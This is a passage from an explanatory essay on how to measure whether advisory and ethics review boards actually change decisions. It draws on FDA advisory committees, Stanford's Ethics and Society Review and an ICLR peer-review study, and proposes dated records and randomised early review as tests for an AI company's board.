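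The decline became steeper in 2025. Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, reports 14 committee meetings of all kinds that year, compared with 38 in 2024. A senior official told reporters in March 2026 that the committees were costly and slow and that their members "do not do their homework". The agency also went against three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16 percent of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to an investment bank's count cited in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to show a change of attitude, because at the old rate three or more departures would occur by chance in about 9 percent of years with seven votes.

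The FDA still convenes its advisory committees. On 30 April 2026 it was due to hold its first meetings on individual drug applications in nine months. Consultants quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* did not see this as a lasting change. The agency's gene therapy advisers have since met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. By the end of September the agency was recruiting new members nationwide, and it called the committees "a cornerstone" of its regulatory process (FDA, 2026).

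The choice of members will also affect the agreement rate. Agency officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, a task career staff used to handle. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* that the agency has also held "expert panels" outside the committee system, and that two of its critics, Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, argue that these may break the law on federal advisory committees. If officials choose advisers who already share their views, agreement could approach 100 percent while the advisers' influence on decisions falls to zero.

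### Stanford's condition for research money

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examines projects much earlier than a drug committee does. Researchers who want money from the university's institute for human-centred AI must describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of professors from fields such as computer science, philosophy and sociology comments on the proposals the institute wants to fund, and the institute releases the money only after the review is complete. The panel's members work for the same university, so it is not a fully external board, and the institute makes the final decision.

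In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who include the review's designers, describe its first year. It covered 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. The panel sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones (39 percent of the total) for further answers, and eventually supported all 41.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 projects answered a survey about the small grants, and 58 percent of them said the review had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent, but that accounts only for chance variation. The share would be about 38 percent if the review had influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't reply, and about 72 percent if it had influenced all of them.

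The figure was lower in the interviews, where only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete part of the project they had changed. One team that studied buildings and well-being thought it might reorganise its whole project around privacy, and another researcher changed how the project worked with local experts. Six more were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work later. Five reported no change, and the last said the panel's comments might have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data.

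The share of researchers who said the review had influenced their design was 58 percent in one sample and 25 percent in another, where they had to give an example. Both figures depend on what researchers remembered and were willing to say. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few had applied because of the review. Even so, the four examples are more convincing than most adoption rates, because the researchers described what they would have done differently.

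Some of the promises would be easy to check now. For example, a team developing a workplace stress sensor promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper from the project, and anyone could read those papers to see whether it did. The plan was to review projects again through their annual grant reports, but the published figures on what researchers changed still appear to come from the first year. Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, report that after five years the review was still a condition of the institute's grants. In the first-year survey, every respondent was willing to go through it again. These findings don't show that the projects became safer.

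### What researchers changed once the reviewers had gone

The best example of checking documents comes from peer review. At the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later versions, read each possible match and found 446 papers that had been resubmitted or published elsewhere. They then compared the part the reviewer had objected to with the same part of the new version.

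Of the 446 papers, 217 showed no change related to the concern. Another 153 showed mainly changes in wording, such as an added paragraph on possible harms. Only 76, or 17 percent, showed changes in methods or procedures, such as removing people's names from the data or adding a safety test.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. A board could be misled in the same way, on a larger scale, if it counts a company's promises as adopted advice.

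The 17 percent figure may also misstate the reviewers' influence. It may be too low, because the study could not include authors who abandoned a project after a flag and traced only about a quarter of the papers that failed. But some authors would have improved their methods without a flag, so the figure may instead be too high. Comparing flagged papers with unflagged ones would have helped. Conference reviewers also have less power than Stanford's panel, which sees a project before it has funding or most of its data.

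### Few studies inside companies

There is little research on AI boards and internal reviews in companies, and since 2024 nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often such a review changed a product. The people who do this work have received more attention, and Deng (2026) reviews 161 studies of them from six years in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. But this research relies on interviews, surveys, workshops and similar methods, which are better for explaining why ethics staff struggle than for counting what they achieve. The obstacles Deng lists include limited training and uneven support from the organisation.

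*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) addresses this question more directly. It draws on interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals at eight American technology companies about their effect on products. The study left out legal and policy teams, and ethics professionals have an interest in believing that their work matters. Interviews with the engineers they advised would have been a useful check.

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) is an interview study of internal boards that review algorithms. To let people speak freely, the interviewers did not record which organisation anyone worked for and promised to destroy the recordings. This is good interviewing practice, but it means nobody can compare an account of a board's success with the organisation's files. A company has its own files, so it could assess its board better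 than any of these studies could.

### A test for an evaluator

An evaluator should work for neither the board nor the staff the board advises. At Stanford, the interviewers came from outside the review and the funding programme. Before seeing any results, the evaluator should also write down what will count as a change, as clinical trial monitoring boards do with their stopping rules.

The table applies the test to the recommendation that the invented company should repeat the hospital test whenever it retrains a released model.

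| Step | What the evaluator's file contains |
|---|---|
| Record the staff's plans before the board speaks | 1 March: the testing plan has one hospital test per model, before release, and no money for more |
| Date the advice | 10 March: the board recommends a test after every retraining |
| Trace the change in a document or system | 20 June: a new version of the plan adds the tests and $40,000 to pay for them, and cites the board |
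| Check again after a year | 10 March the next year: the company has retrained the model four times and tested it three times |
| Count harm avoided and harm caused | One test found a dangerous fault in an update; all three tests delayed an update by four days |

The plan of 1 March is the most important entry, and evaluators cannot collect it afterwards, because staff who dislike the board may remember that they had intended to do everything it suggested. Copying existing budgets, schedules and task lists is safer than asking people what they mean to do. The copy also has to predate the board's influence, which can begin before the board says anything. One Stanford researcher's team spent two hours thinking about misuse before the panel had commented, because it feared embarrassment over "not having thought about obvious downstream harms". A record made just before the panel spoke would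 have missed this effect.

Board members can privately write down how likely they think the company is to accept each recommendation. If every estimate is 90 percent, they are probably asking only for what they expect to get.

Informal advice needs a dated note too, even if it is only one line. A board member may suggest the extra tests over coffee at a research meeting in January. If the engineers add them to the plan in February and nobody has noted the conversation, the file will make it look as if staff had the idea first.

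For the third step, the evaluator needs more than a letter accepting the advice and looks for a new version of a policy, a changed setting or a line in a budget, and ideally a measured result. Turner reports that after the board advised Meta on telling users when it removed content at a government's request, these notifications rose over a year by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram. Those are Meta's own figures, and without seeing the company's earlier plans, an outsider can't tell how much of the rise was due to the board. The evaluator should also ask whoever approved the change why they made it, without mentioning the board first, because a competitor's accident in April, for example, might explain a budget change in June just as well.

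The check after a year shows whether the change has lasted. In the invented case, the company met the board's condition for completion by running the first three tests on time and publishing the results, but then it skipped the fourth. A tracker that stopped at "complete" would not record the skipped test. If the company has replaced the model within the year, the evaluator should check whether the rule applies to the new one.

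### Counting the delays

A board judged only on the harms it prevents will tend to object too often, because nobody records the harm its objections cause. Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median time from advisory committee vote to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. The longer wait protected patients from any drugs that were dangerous or useless, but it also delayed access to any that worked. Much of that wait would probably have happened without a vote, since a drug with poor evidence needs another trial.

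Preparing for a committee meeting costs money even if the meeting is cancelled. Sydnexis, a company with a treatment for short-sightedness, told Lawrence that it had spent millions on preparation before the FDA cancelled its meeting.

To estimate the harm avoided, the invented company could keep a copy of each update from before the board's advice and run the hospital test on both versions. If the original breaks into 20 of the 50 simulated hospitals and the corrected version into three, the correction prevented some real harm, though not necessarily 17 attacks. To estimate the harm caused, suppose that 200 hospitals use the model to find holes in their own defences. If an update that improves the model arrives four days late, they lose 800 hospital-days of better protection. No formula converts one figure into the other, so the evaluator should report both and let the directors weigh them.

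Following up all 100 recommendations this way would be a lot of work, but a random sample of 20 would usually give an estimate within about 20 percentage points of the true share. That is enough to distinguish a board that deserves credit for 30 percent from one that deserves credit for 75 percent.

An organisation that wants stronger evidence can choose at random which projects the board sees early. Suppose it has 40 similar, low-risk projects. The board comments on 20 of them before staff settle their plans and on the other 20 only afterwards. Someone who doesn't know which projects are in which group then counts the plans that staff changed in the meantime. If staff changed eight plans in the first group and two in the second, a gap at least that large in the board's favour would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time if the board's comments had no effect. The board would still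 review the second group before release.
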